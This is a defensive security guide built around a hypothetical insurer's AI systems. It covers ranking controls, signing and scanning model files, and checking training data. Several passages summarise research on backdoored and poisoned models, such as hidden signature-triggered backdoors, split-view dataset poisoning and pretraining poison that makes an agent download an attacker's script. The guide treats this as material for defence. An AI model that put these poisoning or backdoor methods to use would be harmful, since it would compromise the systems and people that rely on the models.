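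Microsoft's assessment takes much less work. It suggests treating a system as critical if its model handles sensitive personal data, if a compromise would badly disrupt the business, or if injury or death is possible. Systems A and C would both be critical, because claims contain medical notes and customers may mention an illness to the assistant. System B might also qualify, depending on what the photos show. These levels help a large company pick out the few systems that matter most among hundreds, but the insurer can't use them to decide which of its three systems to address first.

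Microsoft also suggests ratings for five types of attack. It rates poisoning, for instance, as low likelihood and high impact, and evasion as high likelihood and medium impact. These are starting points, and Microsoft advises security architects, machine learning engineers and people who test AI systems by attacking them to fill in a similar table together. The insurer would have to raise at least the likelihood of poisoning, because claimants write part of System A's training data.

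RAND's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026) rates the difficulty of attacks, not their likelihood. An easy attack may still be rare if nobody can profit from it. To estimate likelihood from a difficulty rating, the insurer also has to consider who would gain from the attack, and it can get that information from its threat models.

### Scoring the controls

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* ranks the controls in its lists by matching them to threats in lists published by OWASP and the Berryville Institute, then calculating a weighted sum for each control. It calls the resulting order a starting point, since an organisation's threats and existing controls may differ.

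Scoring controls by the number of threats they address favours those that affect many threats slightly. In RAND's *Operate*, which covers systems in use, regular monitoring of a model's interface addresses 19 threats, strict input validation addresses 11 and a limit on requests addresses 3. If every threat had the same weight, monitoring would score more than six times as much as the limit. But monitoring only alerts staff to a problem, which they still have to stop. The limit's score also leaves out its effect on model extraction, although slowing extraction is one of the insurer's main reasons for having the limit.

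Some threats appear more than once under different names. One RAND control, which makes programs go through a software interface to reach a model's parameters, is credited with countering "model theft", "model stealing" and "model extraction". These terms come from three lists but describe largely the same threat. Unless the weights used in the ranking correct for this, controls against theft will rank too high.

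Huang and colleagues judge each technique without adding threats together. An assessor examines a system's files and scores each control from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). For every technique in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue that can be assessed from those files, the researchers decided which defences are core, meaning that nothing else can replace them, and which are optional. If any core defence is missing, the technique gets the highest feasibility rating, whatever else the organisation has done.

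They tested the rules on five open-source projects and 54 techniques. For each project, they calculated the effect of raising up to eight general controls, such as vulnerability scanning and incident response, to full strength. The total score fell by 7% to 18%, but the worst technique's score didn't change in any project, because each still lacked a core defence against at least one technique. The researchers also added a software bill of materials and automatic code scanning to their own copies of two projects, which made only one technique in each less feasible.

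The insurer could make the same mistake. It might spend months on patching, encryption and scanning and improve its total score, but still lack the one control that would stop someone from collecting a large payout with a photo of somebody else's car.

The rules always give the same result for the same scores, but people choose the scores. Two assessors scored 15 controls in each of two projects and agreed exactly in 18 of the 30 cases. Nearly all the disagreements were by one level, but in 7 cases one assessor considered a control absent and the other found at least some sign of it. That difference matters because an absent core defence raises a technique to the highest feasibility. The insurer should ask two people to score its controls and discuss every case where only one of them gives a zero.

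### Why multiplying ratings is risky

Many organisations rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiply the two. These ratings only show order, so a 3 is higher than a 1 but not necessarily three times as high.

Suppose the insurer scores a likelihood under 10% as 1 and one between 10% and 60% as 2. It scores a loss between $50,000 and $500,000 as 2 and anything larger as 3. The malicious model file then scores 1 × 3 = 3, and manipulated photos score 2 × 2 = 4. The photos rank higher, although both risks have an expected loss of $100,000 a year. If the malicious file would cost $10 million instead of $2 million, its expected loss would be five times that of the photos, but its score would still be 3.

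The order also depends on the numbers assigned to the ratings. If the insurer labelled its three levels 1, 2 and 5, the malicious file would score 5 and the photos 4, even though the risks would be the same.

Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) describes the general problem with the coloured grids that many companies use to combine such ratings. A grid can rate a small risk above a larger one and give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. When the rarest events do the most damage, using a grid can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Security risks often follow that pattern, as the insurer's two main risks do.

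Huang and colleagues acknowledge that summing their 0-to-3 scores gives only a rough summary, and they rely more on the number of techniques at each level. Dollar estimates can also be wrong, but an estimate of 5% can be checked against later events or lowered to 0.5% to see whether the ranking changes. Two people who agree on a rating of "low" can mean different things by it.

The insurer can still use the published methods to improve its estimates. FRAME's questions about what an attack requires would help it judge how likely the attack is, and the distinction between core and optional defences would help it estimate the share of risk that a control removes. The final order should come from the calculation in dollars and weeks.

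### Dependencies

Controls that depend on others can't be scheduled by savings alone. The signature check needs a model registry, a central store that records which versions the insurer has approved. It also needs protected signing keys, because an intruder with a key could sign a malicious file that the check would accept. If the registry takes two weeks and protecting the keys takes one, the whole job takes six weeks, and the saving per week of work falls from $26,700 to about $13,300, slightly less than for the payout review.

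The insurer shouldn't count all the work on the registry against the signature check, though, because the registry also lets staff find and restore an earlier version of System A after poisoning. When several controls depend on the same component, the insurer should divide their combined savings by the total work, including the work on that component.

Logs are an extreme case because they don't stop any attacks on their own. The formula gives them a saving of zero, so a team that followed it strictly would never create them. But monitoring depends on logs, and staff need a few weeks of records from normal use before they can set a sensible alarm level. Logging should therefore start well before the monitoring project.

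The schedule also depends on who does the work. The signature check needs the infrastructure engineer and the payout review mostly needs claims staff, so the insurer can start both in the third month without deciding which is worth more.

### A plan for the first year

The invented plan below uses 51 of the insurer's 60 person-weeks and keeps nine in reserve. The numbers in brackets are person-weeks.

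| Phase | Work | Total | Exit test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (months 1–2) | Baseline controls (8); inventory and threat models (4) | 12 | The inventory and threat models pass their own exit tests |
| 2 (months 3–5) | Risk ranking (1); model registry and protected keys (3); signature check (3); payout review (4); random claim checks and second labels (4); request limits and permissions for System C's documents (2); logs (2) | 19 | The server refuses an altered model file, and assessors catch at least 12 of 20 staged photos |
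| 3 (months 6–9) | Monitoring (7); checks on training data (6); practice in restoring models (2) | 15 | Staff notice a staged burst of queries the same day and restore last month's System A within four hours |
| 4 (months 10–12) | Repeating the exit tests and fixing faults (4); new risk ranking (1) | 5 | Every earlier test passes again |
| Reserve | Incidents, late work and newly found systems | 9 | None |

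Some work in the second phase doesn't depend on anything in the first. If claims staff are free in the second month, they can start on the payout review while the engineer finishes the baseline controls. A phase's exit test should delay only the work that relies on its result. For example, the insurer shouldn't start monitoring until it has checked that the logs record which account sent each request.

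The target of catching 12 of the 20 staged photos matches the estimate that the review removes 60% of the risk. Twenty photos give only a rough measure of the catch rate, but they would reveal a review that hardly works. Staff should include some photos of the wrong car as well as retouched ones.

The plan leaves out adversarial training, which would take 20 weeks. The reserve would cover less than half of that, and using it on the training would leave nothing for an incident. The insurer should record the decision, the expected saving of $12,000 a year and the events that would make it reconsider, so that nobody later assumes the team forgot it.

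The reserve is 15% of the budget. The insurer will probably need some of it for the AI tools that it missed in its first search. If any money is left in month 11, the team should spend it on the control with the highest saving in the new ranking.

### Cases with a different order

**A safety-critical perception model.** A delivery company's vehicles use a camera model to detect pedestrians. No person can check each image before the vehicle brakes, so the company can't rely on the human review that made adversarial training seem poor value for the insurer. The possible loss is also far larger. Using invented figures, a 2% yearly chance that a manipulated scene causes a $50 million accident gives an expected loss of $1 million a year. If adversarial training took 20 weeks and reduced that loss by 30%, it would save $300,000 a year, or $15,000 per week of work, ten times the insurer's original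 figure.

Adversarial training still might not go first. If the vehicle already carries radar, using it to check the camera's results might take ten weeks and remove half of the risk, which would save $50,000 per week. Adversarial training would then save $7,500 per week on the remaining risk. The company should also be careful with published success rates. In the papers that Shapira and colleagues collected, attacks on digital images succeeded more often than attacks in the physical world, and an attacker who wants to fool a passing vehicle usually has to make a physical change to the street.

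A company should set a minimum level of safety the model must reach before release, and use the ranking only to choose between ways of reaching or exceeding it. It shouldn't leave a known danger to pedestrians in place just because another project has a better return.

**A company that only buys hosted models.** An organisation that only uses assistants like System C has no model file to sign, no training data to check and no way to do adversarial training, so the supplier has to do all three. The buyer's most useful early controls are protecting the credentials for the supplier's service, limiting what data staff and programs send to it, and restricting what the assistant can read or do. Logs and contract terms, such as notice before the supplier changes the model, come next.

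OWASP has a separate threat model for generative models that a company uses without further training. Its steps for risk analysis include checking what outside parties are responsible for, which is easy to neglect because a buyer may assume the supplier watches for prompt injection while the supplier expects the buyer to do it. Microsoft considers a compromise likely to be less severe when a model is off the shelf and receives no other input. That would apply to an assistant that only rewrites marketing copy, but not to one that can open customers' files.

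**A model trained on public web data.** Anyone who can edit a public page may be able to change this model's training data. Checks on the data therefore come before signature checks, which would pass a model trained on poisoned pages.

These checks have to happen before training. If a developer finds a poisoned source afterwards, removing it from the dataset doesn't remove its effect on the parameters, and retraining a large model may cost far more than checking the data would have. Microsoft recommends filtering data from the internet with management's approval, and keeping a complete copy of the data behind every model. Web pages change, so without that copy nobody can go back and see what the model learned from.

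### Checking and reopening the ranking

A colleague who didn't make the estimates should recalculate the table using the low and high ends of each range. If a control moves from near the top to near the bottom, the team must find better evidence for that estimate or explain why it kept the control's ranking. The colleague should also check that each control comes after everything it depends on, and that every postponed control has an owner and an event that would bring it back into the plan.

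Microsoft recommends repeating its assessment once or twice a year. Some events shouldn't wait that long:

| Event | Estimate to revise | Example for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| A system gets a new data source or connection | Likelihood and loss | System B's damage estimates start feeding into System A |
| An attacker succeeds against a supplier or a similar company | Likelihood | Intruders break into the site that hosts System B's base model |
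| The insurer's own checks turn up something new | Likelihood | The random sample contains fraud that System A missed |
| A system handles more money or gets less supervision | Loss | System B starts paying small claims without a handler |
| A control fails its exit test | Share of risk removed | Assessors catch only 6 of the 20 staged photos, which halves the review's saving to $7,500 per week |
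| A tool or supplier makes a control easier | Effort | The cloud host offers signature checks that take one week to set up |

The team should save the old ranking with its reasons and the version of ATLAS it used. Huang and colleagues keep such choices in a signed, versioned file so that another assessor can reproduce the result. For the insurer, a dated copy of the spreadsheet is enough to show whether a control moved because of new evidence or because someone else made the estimates.

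## Integrity checks on model files and software

The insurer ranked the signature check first because a malicious model file could run an attacker's code on its servers. A model is only a set of numbers, but many developers save their models in a format that lets the file run code when opened.

### Why opening a model can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out when someone loads the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risky instructions into three groups: those that import a function or other object from the computer's software, those that call it, and those that change an existing object. A legitimate file uses these instructions to rebuild the model's layers, but a malicious one can use them to run commands with the permissions of whoever loaded it. The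 commands run before the model processes any input, so testing the model afterwards would be too late.

The Safetensors format has no such instructions. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), each file has a header of at most 100 MB that describes the arrays of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. Safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face, but pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and downloaded more than 1,000 times a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based models in 929 of the repositories (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

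Safetensors doesn't protect the files stored alongside the parameters. Some repositories include Python code that defines an unusual model, and the loading library will run that code if the user allows it. An intruder could also tamper with configuration files. For System B, one of these might list what each output number means, and swapping "repaint" and "replace" in that list would change the insurer's payouts without altering any parameters.

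Language models have a similar weak point in the template that arranges the instructions and the user's message. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates that the publisher's signature on a model does not cover. It reports that signing and checking the whole release would prevent the attack, but that open model-sharing sites rarely do this.

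The libraries that load and train models can also run code. The insurer should list the exact version and hash of each library, so that the installer rejects any other file. The installer would then accept a malicious new release, like the package that ran on 15 systems in 2026, only if somebody had added it to the list.

### What scanners miss

A scanner examines a pickle file for suspicious instructions without loading it. Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files.

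| Scanner | Files it could read | False alarms on harmless files | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns count only the files that each scanner could read, which makes the results look better than they are. ModelScan passed 7 malicious files as safe. If those were 8.4% of the malicious files it read, it read 83 of the 92 and failed to read 9. An insurer that admitted every file that raised no alarm would then have let in 16 malicious files. PickleScan's 0% also leaves out unread files, including seven malicious ones with unusual packaging that none of the three existing scanners could read. An unreadable file should therefore fail the check.

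False alarms are also a problem because staff who see many of them will start to ignore them. Hugging Face, which uses PickleScan, had labelled 21 of the popular models "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of models that find objects in images, and they legitimately used a function that attackers also use.

DITTO traces the actions a file would take without carrying them out, then uses a language model to judge whether they look like ordinary model loading. Its false-alarm rate is impressively low, but its developers built the test set, and the results depend heavily on which language model it uses. When they switched to GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. An attacker might also hide text in a file to mislead the language model. One such attempt failed in a preliminary test, but that is too little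 evidence to show whether others would work.

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) found that Hugging Face's scanner had flagged only 5,137 of 13,466 files saved in unsafe formats, or 38%. The scanner missed the other 62% mostly because it looked only for pickle. Those files could carry code but were not known malware.

Actual malware may be rare among popular models. Qin and colleagues inspected 706 of them by hand, including the 21 "unsafe" ones, and found no malicious behaviour. The sample wasn't random, but the finding gives some reason to think the insurer's guess of a 5% yearly chance is too high if the insurer downloads only a few well-known models.

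A restricted loader is another option. It opens a pickle file but allows only functions on an approved list, so it blocks unknown behaviour without having to recognise an attack. However, it also rejects some harmless models. PickleBall, a research loader, failed to open 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation, including 36 of 51 YOLO models. Finding another model might take the insurer a day, a small loss compared with stolen customer records, so it should use a restricted loader first and a scanner as a second check.

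### Hashes, signatures and keys

A hash reveals a change only if the insurer has a trustworthy copy of the original hash. Digital signatures reduce this problem to protecting one key. The signer creates signatures with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models in June 2025. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, it treats a model as a collection of files. The process has four steps:

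1. The signing program computes a hash of every file, including configuration files.
2. It writes the hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key and saves the result in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
4. The recipient's program checks the signature with the public key, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

If anyone changes a single byte of a listed file, the last step fails.

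The publisher should sign the base model, and the insurer should sign its own fine-tuned version. People who can change the model must not be able to use the private key. The insurer can keep the key in a cloud key-management service, which creates signatures on request without revealing the key. System B's servers need only the public key.

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, removes the need to store a private key for years. The signer logs in with an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate that links the signature to that account. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log. An attacker could still steal the account, but its owner might notice an unexpected entry in the log. An insurer that doesn't want to publish its release dates can use a private Sigstore service or an ordinary key, since the OpenSSF format supports both.

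The recipient also has to specify whose signature to accept, because an attacker can validly sign an altered model under their own name. IBM's instructions for checking its Granite models therefore include the account that signed the models. IBM's *Signature verification* still describes the feature as experimental.

Google (2025) recommends checking a model's signature when somebody uploads the model to a sharing site, deploys it or trains it further. Google's guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the computers that trained the model. If somebody has, the signature only protects an already bad model from further changes.

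### How the file was made

The intruder in System A's threat model exploits that assumption by altering the training code, so the insurer itself would sign the bad model. To catch this, the insurer needs build provenance, a record of how a program produced a file.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for such records, which include the system that did the work, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of the software it used, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). The insurer's release process could compare the record with the code changes a second developer approved, and reject a model trained with any other code. The build system should write and sign the record outside the training code's reach so that the intruder can't edit it. Even then, provenance won't reveal a harmful change that the second developer approved by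 mistake, or a false label that an investigator entered.

Provenance also matters when someone converts a model after the publisher signs it. Many people run a quantised version, which stores each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. Quantising changes every file that contains parameters, so the original signature no longer applies. The person who quantised the model can sign the new file, but that proves only who made it. It doesn't show that they started from the publisher's model or added nothing.

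*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) checked whether outsiders could settle this by repeating the conversion. It examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. None recorded all the information needed to reproduce its file exactly, partly because the format has no field for the software environment. For four repositories, the researchers still matched 7 of 8 files bit for bit by working out the missing settings. That is far more work than most users will do, so an insurer that needs a smaller model should download the original and quantise it itself.

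### Who signs models in 2026

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google's model-sharing site, Kaggle, tested a system that automatically signs models under the uploader's identity, which OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes as an experiment and a prototype. The main signing tool was also still at an early stage in October 2025, when Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) carried the label "Alpha".

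The available counts for Hugging Face are older and cover a different method, in which developers sign individual changes to a repository. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 repositories (0.21%). Many of the models the insurer wants will probably have no publisher's signature.

Checking signatures has progressed more slowly than creating them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that companies still have to set up checks by hand on the servers that run models. Ready-made software for Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing servers, checks the signature before the program that uses the model starts. Red Hat includes a version in one of its products.

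### A signed model can contain a backdoor

If System B's publisher planted the yellow-sticker backdoor and then signed the model, the model would pass every integrity check. It would also pass malware scans, because the backdoor is in the parameters and runs no extra code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) therefore treats backdoors and malicious code as separate problems, and malware scanning as a defence against malicious code.

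A publisher may be able to hide a backdoor from any practical test. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove two versions of this result under different assumptions.

The first version works on any classifier. The attacker adds a hidden check for a valid digital signature in tiny details of the input, such as the last digits of a number. If the signature is there, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the attacker's key can feasibly find an input on which the altered model's output differs from the original's. However, this guarantee applies only to people who submit inputs and look at the outputs. Someone who examines the model file might find the check.

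The second version holds even against someone who has the parameters, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but chooses random numbers with a hidden pattern. Distinguishing these from ordinary random numbers would require solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe is beyond any efficient program. For one type of model, the problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the other, it is to find a group of points, all connected to one another, hidden in a large random network.

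This stronger result applies to two simple kinds of model, random-feature models and neural networks with a single hidden layer. It doesn't show that somebody could do the same to a deep image model like System B's, and the paper leaves other popular training methods as an open question. If the mathematical assumptions hold, the result does rule out a general test that would certify any model as free of backdoors.

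Goldwasser and colleagues also consider ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Fine-tuning is unreliable because the first kind of backdoor can be built to survive it. Adding random noise to each input can help, but the defender must know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it. The customer could also require the trainer to prove that it ran the agreed procedure with properly random numbers. This takes much more computation than training alone, and it doesn't suit a customer who also relies on the trainer's expertise to choose the procedure.

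*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on what attackers can hide when they can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned examples. The training process must learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many correctly labelled examples could run the same process and learn the same rule, so the attacker has no secret advantage like the one a cryptographic key provides.

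However, the defender needs those examples, and an insurer that has never seen the yellow sticker has none. The proof covers working out the trigger rule but not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also excludes attackers who choose the random numbers or edit the parameters directly, and System B's publisher could do either.

### What backdoor detection can show

Real attackers may use much simpler backdoors, and detectors are good at finding some of these. TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, spent several years comparing detectors. One approach looks for unusual statistics among the parameters. It is quick, and works best on small models when the defender has similar models for comparison. The other, trigger inversion, searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It needs much more computation but was arguably the most successful in the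 programme's tests, especially on larger models.

A backdoor detector's high test scores can be misleading. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes four detectors that had perfectly separated clean language models from backdoored ones. When they were tried on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. Twelve is a small sample, and in an earlier test on question-answering models the scores hardly fell. Less reliable triggers still matter, though, because an attacker who can submit many claims doesn't need a trigger that works every time.

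Microsoft's newer scanner is designed for language models. It is based on two observations in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026): backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, and they process inputs containing the trigger in a distinctive way. The scanner extracts memorised text and tests pieces of it as possible triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in one test it found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The test used backdoors that always produce a fixed output, and the method may miss triggers that depend on context.

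Suppose the insurer thinks a downloaded language model has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of containing a backdoor. If the scanner finds 36 in every 41 backdoors and raises no false alarms, a clean result reduces that chance to about 0.12%. If half of all backdoors are of a kind the scanner always misses, and it finds 36 in every 41 of the rest, a clean result reduces the chance only to about 0.56%.

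If a detector finds a backdoor, the insurer should discard the model, because Reese and colleagues describe removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model's normal performance as an unsolved problem. System B processes images, so Microsoft's scanner wouldn't help. A detector for image models would need specialist work that isn't in the insurer's plan. The insurer gets more protection from choosing an established publisher and having an assessor review large payouts, since the review works whether a wrong estimate comes from a backdoor, a retouched photo or an ordinary error.

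### Admitting System B's model

The insurer already uses System B, so it has to apply the following procedure to the current model as well as to any replacement.

1. **Admit the base model.** An engineer downloads it to an isolated machine that has no customer data, passwords or internet access once the download finishes. They check the publisher's signature if there is one. Otherwise they compare the hash with one from a separate source, such as a copy that somebody downloaded before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. If no independent hash exists, the inventory should say so.
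2. **Pin the version.** The engineer records the exact revision and its hashes, and copies the files into the insurer's model registry. Fine-tuning jobs and servers use only this copy. If they asked Hugging Face for the latest version, a change by the publisher could enter System B without anyone at the insurer approving it.
3. **Convert the format.** If the model is a pickle file, the engineer scans it, opens it with a restricted loader on the isolated machine and saves the parameters as safetensors. This conversion shouldn't change any numbers, so the engineer can compare every parameter before and after. They also read any Python code that came with the model, and wipe the machine afterwards.
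4. **Sign after fine-tuning.** The training job records the hashes of its output. Once the model passes its accuracy tests and its owner approves it, a separate release program confirms the hashes and signs the whole folder, including the label list and the code that prepares photos. The training job has no access to the signing key.
5. **Verify at load.** Each time a server starts, it copies the model to a folder that no other program can change. It checks the signature, the signer and the version there, then loads that same copy. If it checked one copy and loaded another, an intruder could alter the second.
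6. **Refuse on failure.** The server doesn't load the model and alerts System B's owner. Other servers continue with the version they have already verified. If none is available, claims handlers assess the damage themselves.

The version check in step 5 is easy to forget. An old model still has a valid signature, so an intruder could reinstall one with a known weakness. The registry should list which signed versions the insurer currently allows, and the server should reject the rest.

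If System B won't load files that fail the check, an intruder who can damage the files can also stop it from restarting. The insurer can tolerate this because its staff can assess photos themselves for a few days. A hospital or a vehicle manufacturer may need a second verified copy on separate storage.

### The exit test

A colleague who didn't build the check runs it on a copy of System B's server with the same settings. They start a new server for each test and restore the approved files in between.

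| What the tester does | Required result |
|---|---|
| Starts the server with the approved model | The model loads |
| Changes one byte of the parameters | The server refuses |
| Swaps two damage labels in the configuration | The server refuses |
| Adds a file that isn't in the manifest | The server refuses |
| Deletes the signature | The server refuses |
| Signs an altered model with the tester's own key | The server refuses |
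| Installs a withdrawn version with its original signature | The server refuses |
| Asks the release program to sign a harmless pickle file | The release program refuses |

The first test is necessary because a server that never loads anything would pass the next six. Each time the server refuses a model, the tester also confirms that the alert reached System B's owner and that no part of the model ran. The log is enough for the second check. It must show the verification failure, with no loading step after it.

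The tester then asks the engineers what they would do if the check rejected a good model on a busy Friday afternoon. Many would turn off verification, intending to turn it back on later. If one engineer can do that alone, the insurer fails the test until the change requires a second person's approval, appears in the log and expires within a day.

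## Integrity checks on training data

A valid signature on System A's model proves only that nobody has changed the file since the insurer signed it. The insurer must separately check whether the claims data used to train the model has changed since somebody approved it, whether it came from its recorded source, and whether it was sound when approved.

A hash can show only whether the data has changed since the insurer recorded the hash. If the former contractor relabels a hundred claims before then, the hashes will still match, because the insurer will have computed its hash from the altered labels. To check the data's origin, the insurer needs a provenance record of who supplied each claim and label and which programs have processed them since.

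Data can pass both of these checks and still be false. The fraud ring's 300 claims come from policyholders through the website, and nobody alters them afterwards. Somebody has to investigate the claims to discover that the accidents never happened.

### Poisoning a dataset through its links

Publishers of many large image datasets distribute a list of web addresses, with a caption for each, instead of the images, because storing hundreds of terabytes of other people's images is expensive and raises privacy and copyright problems. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years later.

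Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) how an attacker could exploit the delay. Web domains expire when their owners stop paying for them, and anyone can then buy them. The buyer can put a new picture at an address on the list, and later users will download it with the old caption. The researchers call this split-view poisoning. They estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets they studied. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 of roughly 400 million images.

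To see whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each one, returned an error for every image and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 replaced images, or 0.00025% of the total. The model misclassified the targeted image in 60% of cases. They looked for real attacks of this kind in two datasets and found none. The owner of the one suspicious domain was using it to show adverts.

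Attacking Wikipedia requires a different method because volunteers undo most vandalism quickly. Developers usually train on copies that Wikipedia publishes twice a month, and the program that makes the copies visits articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article just before its turn, and the false text would stay in that copy even if a volunteer removed it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5% of English articles, though they expected Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing to prevent an attack on that scale.

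Published hashes can stop split-view poisoning if users reject every image whose hash has changed. Six of the datasets now include image hashes. But a hash also changes when a website resizes or recompresses a picture, so this rule discards harmless images too. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million, a third of the dataset, still matched their original hashes. Some looser hashes tolerate resizing, but an attacker can design an image to match them. Hashes also protect only users who check them, and nearly all the programs for downloading two older face datasets ignored the hashes provided.

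If the insurer adds public photos of cars to System B's training data, it should download them once, inspect them, keep its own copy and hash it. It can't do this for the base model's original data.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Researchers have often measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look safer, because an attacker would have to supply far more text to reach the same percentage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

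The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest models trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained a passage of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens, to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

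The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by over 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents worked about equally well in the smallest and largest models, although they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

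They found a similar result in fine-tuning. When they trained an existing model to obey harmful requests that included a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

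In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues followed a more dangerous backdoor through every stage of training. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned text, then used clean data to turn each one into an agent that types commands on a computer. The poisoned documents looked like manuals, forum answers and similar texts, and contained the claim that a certain trigger called for downloading and running a script from the attacker's address.

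The backdoor survived the clean training when 0.1% of the text was poisoned. When the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests wouldn't have revealed the backdoor.

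Hu and colleagues tested smaller amounts of poison only with the rare string, and trained only one model for each amount. Success fell from 20.0% with 0.1% of the text poisoned to 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues needed only a tenth as many documents for a reliable backdoor, although their documents were longer and the total amount of poisoned text was similar. The number an attacker needs therefore seems to depend on what the model has to learn. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so their results don't show whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than the percentage.

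The percentage of training data that is corrupted may matter more when an attacker only wants to make a model worse. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the training text and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The increase was roughly *C*ε^*a*, where *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. Doubling the share would therefore multiply that increase by 2^*a*.

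The US National Security Agency's guidance *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, suggests adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data. That may reduce general damage, but a hundredfold increase in clean data hardly weakened the backdoor in the fine-tuning experiment.

None of these studies tested a fraud classifier, so the insurer can't assume that 250 false claims would be enough to plant a backdoor in System A. But it shouldn't dismiss a group of suspicious claims just because they are a tiny percentage of the total.

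### Controls on the claims data

The insurer should start by removing write access that nobody needs, including the former contractor's. Claimants should be able to add claims only through the website, and investigators should add labels only through their case system. Nobody should edit a stored record directly. A correction should be a new entry, signed by the person who made it, as the NSA recommends. For System B, each cropped or resized photo that the insurer keeps for training should also get its own entry.

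The insurer will sometimes have to delete a customer's data. If it hashes every record separately, it can remove one claim, log the reason and still show that the others haven't changed.

Each week, before training starts, the insurer should save a snapshot (a fixed copy) of the data the new model will learn from. A separate program hashes and signs it, as with the model files. The training job checks the signature and hashes and stops if either check fails. The NSA advises auditing the whole database after such a failure. The job also writes the snapshot's hash into the model's inventory record, so staff can later find out which claims each model learned from. If a claim takes up 20 kilobytes (an invented figure, like the insurer's others), a year of weekly snapshots would take up only about 108 gigabytes.

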